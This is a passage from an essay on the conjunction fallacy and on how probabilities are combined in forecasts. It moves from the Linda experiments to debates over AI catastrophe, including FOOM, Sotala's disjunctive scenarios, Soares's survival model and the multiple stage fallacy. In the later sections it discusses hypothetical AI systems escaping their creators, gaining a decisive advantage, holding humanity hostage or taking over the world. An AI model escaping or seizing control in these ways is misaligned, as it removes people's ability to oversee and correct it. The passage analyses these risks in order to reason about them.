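The evidence is less clear when each person sees only one version. In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky asked students to estimate how many women like Linda fit various descriptions. Most of those who judged both "bank tellers" and "bank tellers and active feminists" obeyed the conjunction rule. But when separate groups each judged only one of these descriptions, the average estimate was higher for the feminist bank tellers.

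Ralph Hertwig thought the ambiguity of the word "and" explained the fallacy. Few people who hear "We invited friends and colleagues" would think that every guest was both a friend and a colleague. Similarly, "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists. He tested clearer wording on groups of 30 students in Munich, who estimated how many of 1,000 women fit each description. Their average estimates were 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists" and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

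Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in what they called an adversarial collaboration. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes three experiments in which each person judged only one of the key phrases. Hertwig predicted that "bank tellers and are feminists" would be clear enough to remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. The researchers also varied the number of "filler" categories, such as high school teachers, that people had to estimate alongside the key phrase. The table gives the average estimates out of 100 women like Linda.

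| Phrase | One filler | No filler | Five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held with fillers and Hertwig's held without them, which neither had expected. Kahneman called the result without fillers "a complete surprise" and suggested that people read a phrase more carefully when they see it alone. Hertwig pointed out that adding five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers but barely changed the estimate for "and are". He concluded that researchers can produce or remove the effect by choosing the fillers.

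This is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument. The people who gave the statements about Linda average ranks of 3.3 and 4.4 were comparing each statement with others in a list. A single forecast in a book is not part of such a list, so it looks more like the condition in which clear wording removed the effect.

Twenty years later, a much larger experiment found the effect again. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues tested 1,032 people online without any fillers. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists". Adding the feminist detail roughly doubled the estimate, and the clearer wording made no difference.

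The same people read about James, a rebellious college dropout from a Bohemian family, and here adding a detail did not raise their estimates. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like James were Republicans, against 15.2 for "Republicans and artists" and 15.6 for "Republicans and are artists". Chandrashekar and colleagues suspect that James's description fits an artist less well than Linda's fits a feminist. People thought that 58 of 100 women like Linda were feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James were artists.

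### Which details mislead people?

The difference between Linda and James suggests that some details mislead people much more than others. A Less Wrong post called "The Conjunction Fallacy Does Not Exist" treated this variation as a reason to reject the fallacy altogether, arguing that the error doesn't occur for every A and B and that researchers produce it with misleading context. Someone replied that nobody had claimed it always occurs. Most people can see that a cure for cancer is more likely than a cure for cancer and a flood, but they can still get the Linda problem wrong.

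Another reader was willing to blame the researchers for the confusion but argued that the problem would remain, because distracting context is also common outside the laboratory. He said he had fooled himself with his own overly detailed plans.

The psychologist Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi and colleagues have a more exact account of which details do the damage. They distinguish how probable a detail is from how much the evidence supports it. Evidence *e* supports a claim *h* when it makes the claim more probable than it was before:

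P(h given e) > P(h)

Almost everyone owns an umbrella. Learning that someone has a degree in violin performance barely changes the probability that they own one, so the degree doesn't support that claim. It strongly supports the claim that they give music lessons, even though that is still less likely than owning an umbrella.

In one of their experiments, people learned that O. has a violin degree and chose the most probable of three statements:

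- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Of the people who broke the rule, 83% chose the music lessons and 17% chose the umbrella. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers added skiing and 21% added a driving license, even though people had judged the license more probable. The review chapter presents this as a more precise version of representativeness, so the explanation Yudkowsky favored still holds in a refined form.

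For a reader of futurists, the details to watch are therefore the ones that the rest of the story seems to call for. In the story about nanotechnological war, an arms race follows naturally from a broken treaty, so a reader who would have questioned it elsewhere may accept it.

Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, offer a very different explanation, in which people follow probability theory but make random slips. To judge how likely A is, a person recalls a sample of cases and counts those in which A happened. Each time, there is some chance *d* of misreading the case, by counting an A as a non-A or the reverse. The average estimate is then

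(1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

The same formula applies to "A and B". If *d* is 0.1, the earlier figures of 0.02 for bank tellers and 0.012 for feminist bank tellers give average estimates of 0.116 and 0.110. These are so close that random variation will often put them in the wrong order. This fits the finding that the error is most common when A is unlikely and B is likely. Error rates in one study ranged from 10% to 85%, depending on the probabilities.

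Costello and Watts also cite evidence against representativeness. People made the mistake just as often about the eyes and hair color of aliens from imaginary planets, for whom they had no stereotype. They also made it about pairs such as "Linda is active in the feminist movement and Bill plays jazz", which are about two different people.

But the umbrella result is a problem for this account, because if random slips were the main cause, the more probable detail should have attracted more of the wrong answers. The original version of the model also can't produce error rates above 50%, which is why Costello and Watts extended it. In the original version, the average estimate for "A and B" can't be higher than the average for "A", so slips of that kind can't explain why the estimate for Linda doubled in 2021.

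### When a detail carries information

None of this addresses Loosemore's argument about the earthquake, that a detail might tell people something they hadn't considered. Years later, a reader of *Burdensome Details* gave an unusually clear example. The reader presented a number of about 180 digits, asked how likely it was to be composite (the product of smaller whole numbers) with a factor beginning with the digit 2, and then named a factor. Finding one would take a computer years of processing time, but checking the one provided takes seconds. Someone could therefore reasonably be more confident in the detailed claim after seeing the factor than in the plain claim before seeing it.

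A smaller number, 8,633, illustrates this. You can quickly see that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and about 60% of numbers of that size that aren't divisible by any of those are composite. If someone then tells you that 8,633 is composite and that 89 is a factor, you can multiply 89 by 97, get 8,633, and be certain that it is composite.

| | 8,633 is composite | 8,633 is composite and 89 is a factor |
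|---|---|---|
| Before the multiplication | about 60% | about 1% |
| After it | 100% | 100% |

The conjunction rule holds in both rows. The detailed claim looks more probable only if you compare its 100% after the multiplication with the plain claim's 60% before it. Another reader replied that the rule applies to judgments based on the same information, and doing the multiplication added information. The first reader still thought the example mattered for real forecasters, who can't work out everything that follows from what they know. Their honest estimates may go up when somebody points out a possibility.

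Loosemore's students may have been in this position. One group gave 2.2% to a deadly flood from any cause, and another gave 3.1% to a deadly flood from an earthquake. If the first group had only ordinary floods in mind, the right total would be about 5.3%, and the first group's number would be the mistaken one. That wouldn't entirely excuse the second group, which by Loosemore's own account gave the chance of a deadly earthquake without considering whether it would cause a flood.

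To test whether people have learned something from a detail, one could ask them the plain question again after they hear it. People who had simply forgotten about earthquakes should now rate a flood from any cause at least as likely as a flood from an earthquake. If they don't, they are committing the fallacy. The problem about Mr. F.'s heart attack comes close to this test because people could see both statements and consider his age. Even so, 58% got it wrong.

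People probably learned nothing from the mention of Linda's feminism. An earthquake can cause a flood, but being a feminist doesn't lead someone to become a bank teller. Mentioning feminism gives no reason to think that more women like Linda work in banks, so the higher estimate in 2021 looks like a plain mistake.

A futurist's details can inform people, as the earthquake might have. A reader of Kurzweil who had never thought of reverse-engineering the brain as a possible route to AI might reasonably become more confident that someone will build AI. But the reader should then raise the estimate for AI *by any route*, not just for AI by reverse-engineering the brain.

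Loosemore also doubted that futurists were making the kind of argument the rule applies to. If a prediction strictly depended on several things all being true, and the futurist had botched the probabilities, Loosemore was happy for Yudkowsky to "wap 'em on the head with the Conjunction Fallacy". But he thought many futurists were listing factors that might contribute to an outcome, or giving several partly independent arguments for it.

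## Does the case for AI catastrophe need many things to be true at once?

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky defended a dramatic forecast of his own in a debate with Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias. He argued that a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. This is known as a hard takeoff or an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky called it "FOOM". Hanson objected that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community, so an isolated project was unlikely to outrun everybody else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a later in-person debate.

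Yudkowsky's own story looked suspiciously detailed by the standard he had applied to Kurzweil. A few programmers in a basement build a machine, the machine rewrites itself, and then it takes over the world. Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* that the forecast was stronger than it looked because he had several partly independent arguments for it, any one of which might be enough. Loosemore had offered a similar defense of other futurists.

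He gave three, each short enough to fit on a T-shirt:

- Computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, so what happens when computers are doing the research?
- Human brains are designed much like chimpanzee brains but are far more powerful, so small improvements in design must bring large gains.
- Human brains are only four times as big as chimpanzee brains, and an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much computing power.

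Yudkowsky wouldn't have believed a T-shirt slogan by itself, so he first worked out some details to check that the argument could be coherent. If he could then shorten it back into a slogan, he took that as a sign that the conclusion didn't need all the details to be true at once.

The test can miss requirements, because a slogan can leave them out as easily as it leaves out unnecessary details. The slogan about doubling assumes that computer research is limited by thinking rather than by the time it takes to run experiments or build factories. The arguments also aren't fully independent. Two of them rely on a comparison with chimpanzees, and a reader pointed out that bottlenose dolphins have brains about as large as ours without being massively more powerful than other dolphins. If comparing brains is misleading, both arguments fail.

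Another reader complained that Yudkowsky kept giving arguments that FOOM was possible and implying that they proved it was inevitable. An outcome can still be unlikely even if there are several routes to it. Three independent routes with a 5% chance each give only a 14% chance that at least one comes true. In the 2011 debate, Hanson said that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody ought to be working on it, and that they disagreed only about the probability.

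Yudkowsky bet on his view. A reader called Unknown predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without considering safety at all, and that the world wouldn't end. Yudkowsky took $10 from Unknown and promised to pay $1,000 if both happened. At that price, he would expect to lose money if he gave the prediction much more than a 1% chance.

### Lottery tickets and Planck times

Yudkowsky's other defense was that some of his boldest claims were "antipredictions", which sound bold but only deny that the outcome falls in a small part of the possibilities. He illustrated this with a news story about a new lottery in Australia, in which a reporter asked a man on the street his odds of winning and he answered, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't."

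The man had divided the future into two outcomes, winning and losing, and treated them as equally likely, although only one combination of balls wins and millions lose. "You won't win the lottery" is therefore an antiprediction. The number of combinations is enough evidence for it, even though nobody can prove he won't win.

Yudkowsky thought the same about aliens. He believed that only a tiny fraction of possible minds would have a sense of humor, so "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor" was a less specific forecast than it sounds. A reader replied that useful traits may evolve repeatedly. Rhyme, for instance, makes poems easier to remember, even though it seems like a human quirk, and humor might be useful too. Another reader answered that a creature that lived alone would have no use for humor. Counting possible minds can't settle this disagreement, because it is about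 how minds evolve.

The lottery works as an example because the machine gives every combination the same chance. Yudkowsky's antiprediction about AI had no such mechanism to justify equal chances. He claimed that if an AI takes off at all, it will probably do so in "less than a week or more than a century". A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century, and he thought a takeoff was unlikely to fall in so narrow a range. He added that a faster AI would overtake any that needed more than a century, which leaves takeoffs of less than a week.

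The range looks narrow only on a scale like Yudkowsky's, which is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in time gets the same weight. His scale ran from the Planck time (about 5 × 10^−44 seconds) to the age of the universe. The table spreads probability evenly over that scale and two others.

| Scale | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, Planck time to age of universe | 81% | 6% | 13% |
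| Logarithmic, one second to 1,000 years | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Ordinary, zero to 1,000 years | 0.002% | 10% | 90% |

The chance of a takeoff in under a week falls from 81% to almost nothing, even though no fact about AI has changed. Yudkowsky's scale is also an odd choice for computers, because more than half of its tenfold steps cover times too short for a two-gigahertz processor to perform one operation.

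Yudkowsky called this "a pretty naive version of the timescale story". When he used the Planck time again in another post, Hanson compared himself to the woman in a Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. Hanson objected that none of this showed how easily an AI could find many powerful improvements.

On December 11, Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument didn't require a takeoff in a week, and that one lasting two years would do. Two years falls inside the range he had called too narrow to expect, so he could keep the argument without the antiprediction. But a slower takeoff also requires that nobody stop the AI partway through. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of".

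### Castles and supermarkets

In August 2010 Alexander Kruel, a German reader, asked Less Wrong for the evidence behind the SIAI's claims. His post *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* (Kruel 2010) described a framework of estimates that supported one another but might rest on nothing, which in German he would call a castle in the air. Yudkowsky answered that Kruel had the structure wrong. He said FOOM was "the conclusion of a lot of other disjunctive lines of reasoning", not an unsupported premise, and most of the predictions were antipredictions.

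Another participant in the thread put Kruel's worry in terms of probability. They said Yudkowsky's claims seemed to depend on "long chains of reasoning" and asked whether every link was so close to certain that the whole chain was too. The same person suggested that the reasoning might instead be a web that could survive the loss of a few strands.

Yudkowsky replied that the positive arguments were simple and that the long ones only refuted other people's mistakes. He argued that AI will be fast because most possible artificial minds don't run at human speed. He also argued that it will be "unFriendly", meaning its goals won't be good for people, because most possible minds are unFriendly and most obvious methods for building a Friendly one fail. He conceded that the argument about self-improvement was almost complicated.

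The claim about unFriendly minds has two parts. The first, that most possible minds are unFriendly, is an antiprediction, like saying that a lottery ticket will lose. But engineers don't pick minds at random. They choose a design, test it and throw out the ones that misbehave. So Yudkowsky also needs the second part, that the obvious methods fail, which is an ordinary claim about engineering that may or may not be true.

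Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked with SIAI, argued in a draft paper the next year that an intelligence explosion might be fairly likely because it "can come about through many different paths", like the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets. Citing Tversky and Kahneman, they added that people tend to underestimate how likely such events are.

People do tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. Bar-Hillel's bettors, for example, undervalued the bet on drawing at least one red marble. But they knew that 10% of the marbles were red and that each draw was independent. Nobody knew the chance of any route to an intelligence explosion or whether the routes were independent, and we can't work out either from a general tendency to guess too low.

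Kruel quoted the draft at the top of *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* (2011) and answered it with an example. Someone predicts that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. The prediction seems to have many ways of coming true, because she might be hungry, thirsty, or in need of a coffee machine. But she will buy something only if she has some need, *and* has money, *and* the supermarket is open.

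Kruel concluded that a prediction is "only at most as probable as its basic requirements". If the supermarket has a 40% chance of being open, the chance that Mary buys something there can't be more than 40%, however many reasons she has to go. For AI, he thought the neglected requirements were artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks) and explosive self-improvement. SIAI's many arguments all seemed to depend on both.

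This was the best point any critic made in these years, but Kruel then took it too far. He argued that defining these terms precisely would reveal more and more statements that all had to be true, and so lower the probability. But spelling out a definition doesn't lower the probability. If "Linda is a bank teller" is expanded into "Linda has a job, her employer is a bank, and she serves customers at the counter", the same 20 women in 1,000 still fit.

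A longer post, *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), finally named the requirements. Kruel listed five premises for FOOM:

1. Fast self-improvement is logically possible.
2. It is physically possible.
3. It is economically feasible.
4. It is what happens by default when someone creates AGI.
5. Humans will develop AGI quickly, not gradually.

He wrote the probability of FOOM as the probability that all five premises are true and called the case "strongly conjunctive". But the third premise already includes the first two, because anything economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is also logically possible. These three premises therefore give a critic who doubts economic feasibility only one reason for doubt.

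Kruel listed four more premises for a different conclusion, that SIAI deserved donations. These included the premises that SIAI could solve the problem of Friendly AI and that its research wouldn't help someone build a dangerous AI. They don't affect how likely a catastrophe is. A person could think AI very dangerous and still doubt that a particular small nonprofit would help.

### "Too many ANDs"

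Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had been arguing with SIAI's supporters about that. In May and June 2011 he discussed it by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to SIAI. Tallinn thought there was a double-digit percent chance of dying in an AGI disaster.

In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky argued that SIAI's work matters only if a superintelligent machine appears practically overnight and also takes the form of a program that rewrites its own code. Tallinn replied that a sudden takeoff could happen in other ways. For example, a group of scientists could upload their minds to computers and then build an AGI very quickly. He thought people should prepare for all of these possibilities.

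Karnofsky imagined a safer kind of AGI that would be like Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. The AGI would predict the results of different actions, report the best one and leave the decision to a person. It would be dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted to conquer the world, but research on giving an AI good goals wouldn't help much with that.

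On June 24 Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's view as he understood it: leaving aside other disasters, there was a more than 99% chance that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, AND it would have no harmful side effects, AND nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. Tallinn gave this a probability of less than 10% "based on the 'too many ANDs' heuristic alone", and probably less than 1% once he considered the other evidence.

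So the donor to SIAI was now using the critics' argument, and it is no stronger when he uses it. Three conditions have a joint probability of just under 10% if each has a 46% chance given the ones before it, but 73% if each has a 90% chance. Counting the ANDs therefore doesn't show that the total is below 10%.

Karnofsky replied that this wasn't quite his position. He thought it most likely that narrower AI tools would make SIAI's research obsolete before anyone built an AGI. He also saw a strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and the conversation would look silly in 50 years. The Google Maps machine was only a third way SIAI's work could turn out useless, so his own case could also be right in several ways.

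Karnofsky also saw why he and Tallinn kept talking past each other. People can reword any prediction, he said, until it seems to be "the product of indefinitely many conjunctions". He thought the scenario in which SIAI's work was useful depended on a long list of questionable things, and Tallinn thought the same of the Google Maps scenario. Karnofsky agreed with Tallinn that there is only one mathematically correct way to handle conjunctions, but they disagreed about what to multiply when nobody has well-defined probabilities.

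A year later, in the much harsher *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky called SIAI's argument for the importance of its work "both wrong and poorly argued". He also rejected the idea that even a tiny chance of the argument being right would justify a donation, and said that prominent people at SIAI seemed to reject that idea too.

### Two ways to write the same claim

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher who had summarized the Hanson debate, set out to list the routes properly. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) complained that most discussion had assumed one story, in which a research group develops an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. He thought this could happen, but that focusing too much on any single scenario was a mistake.

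In the chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Sotala breaks the story of an AI catastrophe into parts and looks for alternatives to each. The parts include how an AI might become dangerously capable, how it might gain the freedom to act on its own, when it might turn against humanity, and how many AIs might be involved. An AI could gain a "decisive" advantage, enough to dominate the world completely, or only a "major" one, enough to cause a catastrophe.

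Some of the alternatives don't involve a sudden takeoff. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016), a series of blog posts that led to the chapter, describes four ways for AIs to gain a decisive advantage. In one, AIs make up a growing share of the economy, and people have a growing incentive to hand control over to them. The four can also combine. For example, an AI that had gained power gradually might later find a way to become far more powerful.

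This answers part of Kruel's objection that every argument for AI risk assumed AGI and explosive self-improvement. Sotala's chapter also covers dangerous abilities that could appear in narrower systems, well before superintelligence, so catastrophe need not require either AGI or explosive self-improvement.

But although the choices within each part of Sotala's scenarios are alternatives, a catastrophe needs several of the parts together. An AI that is free to act won't cause one if it can't do much harm, and neither will a very capable AI that never turns against anyone.

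Suppose an AI catastrophe requires dangerous abilities, freedom to act and a motive to do harm, and that there are three independent routes to each, every one with a 30% chance. The chance of at least one route to a given requirement is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and the chance of meeting all three requirements is about 28%. A story that names one route to each requirement has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, which understates the total risk because it ignores the other 26 possible stories. Adding up the probabilities of all 27 stories gives 73%, which overstates the risk because it counts their overlaps many times.

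One can describe this risk as 27 stories joined by OR, each of which needs three things to be true, or as three requirements joined by AND, each of which can be met in three ways. The two descriptions are logically equivalent. A commenter on Kruel's 2011 post had already made this point, calling the post's title a false dichotomy because any claim of this kind can be written either as ORs of ANDs or as ANDs of ORs.

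So calling an argument "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" doesn't establish how likely its conclusion is. Another reader told Kruel that he had shown only that the case for AI risk *might* depend on many things, and that the discussion needed the actual list. This reader's own ten-minute attempt listed four conditions. Three of them each seemed to the reader at least 98% likely, which makes the chance of all three about 94%. The fourth was the problem that SIAI was trying to solve.

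The EA Forum topic page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* cites Joseph Carlsmith's model of AI risk, in which six conditions must all hold, as an example of a conjunctive model, and Nate Soares's as a disjunctive one. It calls both kinds simplifications, because a real disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is.

### Soares and the narrow path to survival

Soares, who then ran MIRI, published his model in 2022 because people kept misunderstanding him. He thought most possible futures ended in ruin and few in survival, and he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. People thought he was predicting one of a few unlikely futures that ended in disaster, so they couldn't see how he was so confident.

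His model, which he called a toy, has three main requirements for survival:

1. *The world has to be in a state where someone can use AGI to make things go well.* There must be some way of using it that prevents anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading organization must know of this plan and accept it. That organization needs enough time to build the system, align it (make it pursue the goals its builders intend) and put it to use. So it probably needs a lead of several years, unless all its rivals are cautious and friendly. Governments must also not get in the way.
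2. *Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment.* They must see every lethal problem early enough to fix it, and their work must shape how the AGI is built. They also have to do much of it before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off from deploying a misaligned one until they finish.
3. *The organization that builds the AGI has to work well on the inside.* Its teams must care about alignment in the right way, and its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure. Staff must notice warning signs and have the standing to act on them. The team must not split up or leak its technology.

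The logic is the same as in Karnofsky's argument about SIAI. If survival requires A, B and C, then the failure of any one of them is enough for disaster. Suppose each has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all three hold is 12.5%, which leaves an 87.5% chance of disaster. A skeptic could instead describe a takeover as three things that must all go right *for the AI*, give each the same 50%, and get a 12.5% chance of disaster.

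The disagreement is therefore mostly about what happens by default, when people do nothing special. Soares thinks the default is destruction, so avoiding it requires each safeguard to work. If AI behaves tolerably by default, a disaster happens only if each step leading to it occurs. Listing more safeguards or more steps toward disaster won't show which default is right.

Soares saw that his requirements weren't independent, since a civilization that handled one of these problems well would probably handle the others well too. He wrote that no list of further problems could push his estimate of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. He also noted that some requirements could substitute for others, so a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run organization.

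His readers found requirements on the other side that he hadn't listed. One was surprised that the model didn't state as a premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, and added that an AI might do things people don't want without causing extinction. A long reply defended the missing premise, arguing, for example, that evolution never selected human brains for science, and that AI went from its first win against a professional Go player to being unbeatable in about a year.

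### What the routes have in common

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who shares much of Soares's pessimism, found another requirement of this kind. He thought many of Soares's scenarios relied on the belief that alignment is hard, which made the argument less disjunctive than it seemed. Byrnes shared that belief, and he noticed that he had assumed it in an earlier essay without stating it. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that alignment will be very hard for future AIs that learn mainly from reward and not by imitating people.

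If alignment turns out to be easy, most of Soares's second requirement is met automatically, and a leak or a quarrel inside the organization matters much less. Every listed route to disaster therefore requires alignment to be hard, so their combined probability can't exceed the probability that it is.

Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 7% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. Now suppose that none of them can happen unless alignment is hard, that there is a 30% chance it is hard, and that the 7% estimates apply only if it is. The total is then 0.3 × 0.52, or about 15%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 30%.

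If the person had already allowed for the chance that alignment is easy when estimating 7%, each route has a 7% chance overall and a 23% chance if alignment is hard (7% divided by the 30% chance that it is hard).

| What the 7% means | Chance of at least one of ten |
|---|---|
| Each route's chance, with no shared precondition | 52% |
| Each route's chance if alignment is hard | 15% |
| Each route's chance overall, when all need alignment to be hard | 28% |

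The same list of ten routes at 7% each can therefore imply a total risk of 52%, 28% or 15%. Anyone who offers such a list should say what conditions all the routes depend on, how likely those conditions are, and whether the probability given for each route already accounts for them.

A defender of the many-routes argument can respond by looking for routes that don't need the precondition. Byrnes mentions two in a footnote. One is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of the world bit by bit and no AI seizes it. The other is that attacking may become much easier than defending.

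Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, made a fuller version of this response in 2026. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. Harms objected that the stages left out other ways catastrophe could happen. People might deliberately use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon, one power-hungry AI might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all others were aligned, and there might be dangers that nobody has thought of.

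The blogger had in fact considered misuse separately and given it 8%, about three times his figure for misalignment. So by his own estimates, most of the danger lay outside the five-stage story. Harms also applied the argument to the opposite outcome, much as Soares had. He wrote that "Humans remain in power" is a story too, and that it is "vulnerable from many directions".

Unknown dangers are a weaker addition to the list, because nobody can estimate them directly and there may also be future safeguards that nobody has thought of. The blogger himself made a related point when he wrote that people sometimes multiply too many stages and sometimes forget to multiply at all.

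Reducing the risk from one route to catastrophe can also increase the risk from another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, reviews several bad futures and counts control by a small unelected group as a bad outcome alongside control by AI. Such a group could use perfectly obedient AI to take power, so this route doesn't require alignment to be hard. The post raises concerns about remedies that hand more control to a "good" AI, reduce competition between AI companies or restrict advanced AI to a "blessed few". A treaty that left one closely watched laboratory in charge of the most powerful systems might make an accidental takeover less likely and a deliberate one more likely.

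## When does multiplying the steps give too low an answer?

Karnofsky told Tallinn in 2011 that people can reword any prediction until it looks like a product of endless conjunctions. Yudkowsky named one way of doing this in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post from March 2016. Someone lists the stages on the way to an event, gives each a probability, multiplies them and ends up with a tiny number. Yudkowsky used to call this the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", until a reader called Graehl pointed out a problem with the name. Loosemore had used the same phrase in 2006 for a different complaint.

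People who have learned the lesson of the Linda problem are easily misled this way. They know that every extra condition lowers the probability, so a long list of conditions looks to them like careful reasoning. The chain rule guarantees the right product only if every number in it is right, and Yudkowsky thinks the numbers tend to go wrong in three ways.

### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is Nate Silver's August 2015 article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's essay on the explanatory website Arbital, lists the stages: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance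 of passing each one, and 0.5 to the sixth power is about 1.6%.

By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four steps. If 50% was right for each of the remaining two, he now had a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky objects to the 25%, because Silver's numbers implied that Trump would still be an underdog after winning four times in a row. He doesn't object to the 2% as such, since a low starting estimate "might not have been crazy" and unlikely things sometimes happen.

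The comparison is a little unfair to Silver. By March, traders had seen how Trump won and which rivals had quit, while Silver in August had to average over all the ways Trump might get that far, however narrowly. Correcting the last two stages raises the forecast only to 4.6%, using 50% for each of the first four stages and 74% for the last two together.

Other people blamed the inputs. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that Silver's team had compared Trump to flimsy earlier candidates such as Herman Cain, and that Silver still gave Trump only a 12 or 13% chance in January. In a long post-mortem in May, Silver admitted that he hadn't built a real statistical model. Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016). Wang thought the data had long pointed to Trump. If so, the 50% figures were guesses, and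 multiplying them only made the result look more rigorous than it was.

### Easy worlds and hard worlds

The first error Yudkowsky describes is multiplying unconditional probabilities. He suspects Silver imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the next spring, instead of a Trump who had already beaten everyone's expectations four times. Knowing the chain rule isn't enough to prevent this. Yudkowsky thinks people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

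Suppose a project has six steps, and we think we are equally likely to live in an "easy" world, where each step succeeds 95% of the time, or a "hard" one, where each succeeds 35% of the time. Within each world, the steps are independent. Taken alone, each step has a 65% chance of success, the average of the two. Multiplying the six 65% chances together gives 7.5%.

The right answer is 36.8%, the average of the 73.5% chance that all six steps succeed in the easy world and the roughly 0.2% chance that they do in the hard world. The table shows where the difference comes from.

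| Step | Chance this is the easy world, if all earlier steps succeeded | Chance the step succeeds | Correct running total | Running total at 65% a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 73% | 79% | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 88% | 88% | 45% | 27% |
| 4 | 95% | 92% | 41% | 18% |
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 39% | 12% |
| 6 | 99% | 95% | 36.8% | 7.5% |

Each success is evidence for the easy world, so after five successes the sixth step has about a 95% chance of working. The 65% figure is the chance that step six works when we don't know how the earlier steps went, so it is much too low once the first five have worked.

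Trump's popularity with Republican voters was a hidden factor of this kind, and the party's rules added another. In *Did data journalism lose*, Wang wrote that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the nomination rules to tilt the contest toward him, so surviving the early stages made the later ones easier.

A blogger called aront argued in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that this error causes most of the inaccuracy in staged estimates, and that people pay too much attention to optional stages instead. According to aront, the hidden factor is often the forecaster's own outlook. Someone who believes that large institutions never manage anything will give a low probability to every stage that involves one. If three such stages succeed, that belief is probably wrong, and the forecaster should raise the probability of the fourth. But people find it easier to imagine a particular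 event going differently than to imagine that their general view of the world is wrong.

aront adds that people usually make these estimates because someone disagrees with them. Every stage that succeeds is then also evidence that the other person understands the subject better, even if the forecaster can't see why. A trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday, even if the reasons for the four trades had nothing to do with each other.

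The claim that staged estimates come out too low rests mostly on argument, and aront knew of no good evidence that it happens in practice. A reader tried to support the claim with a calculation, which assumed that a good estimator has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the next five. The chance of not underestimating any of the six is then only 8%. But this calculation itself multiplies six middling probabilities to get a small one, which is the same method that is in dispute. It also assumes that one underestimate makes the product too low, when an overestimate at another stage could cancel it.

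Multiplying the steps gives too low an answer when success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Ignoring dependence between steps can also make the answer too high, as it did with the feminist bank tellers among the 1,000 women like Linda.

### Stages that aren't required

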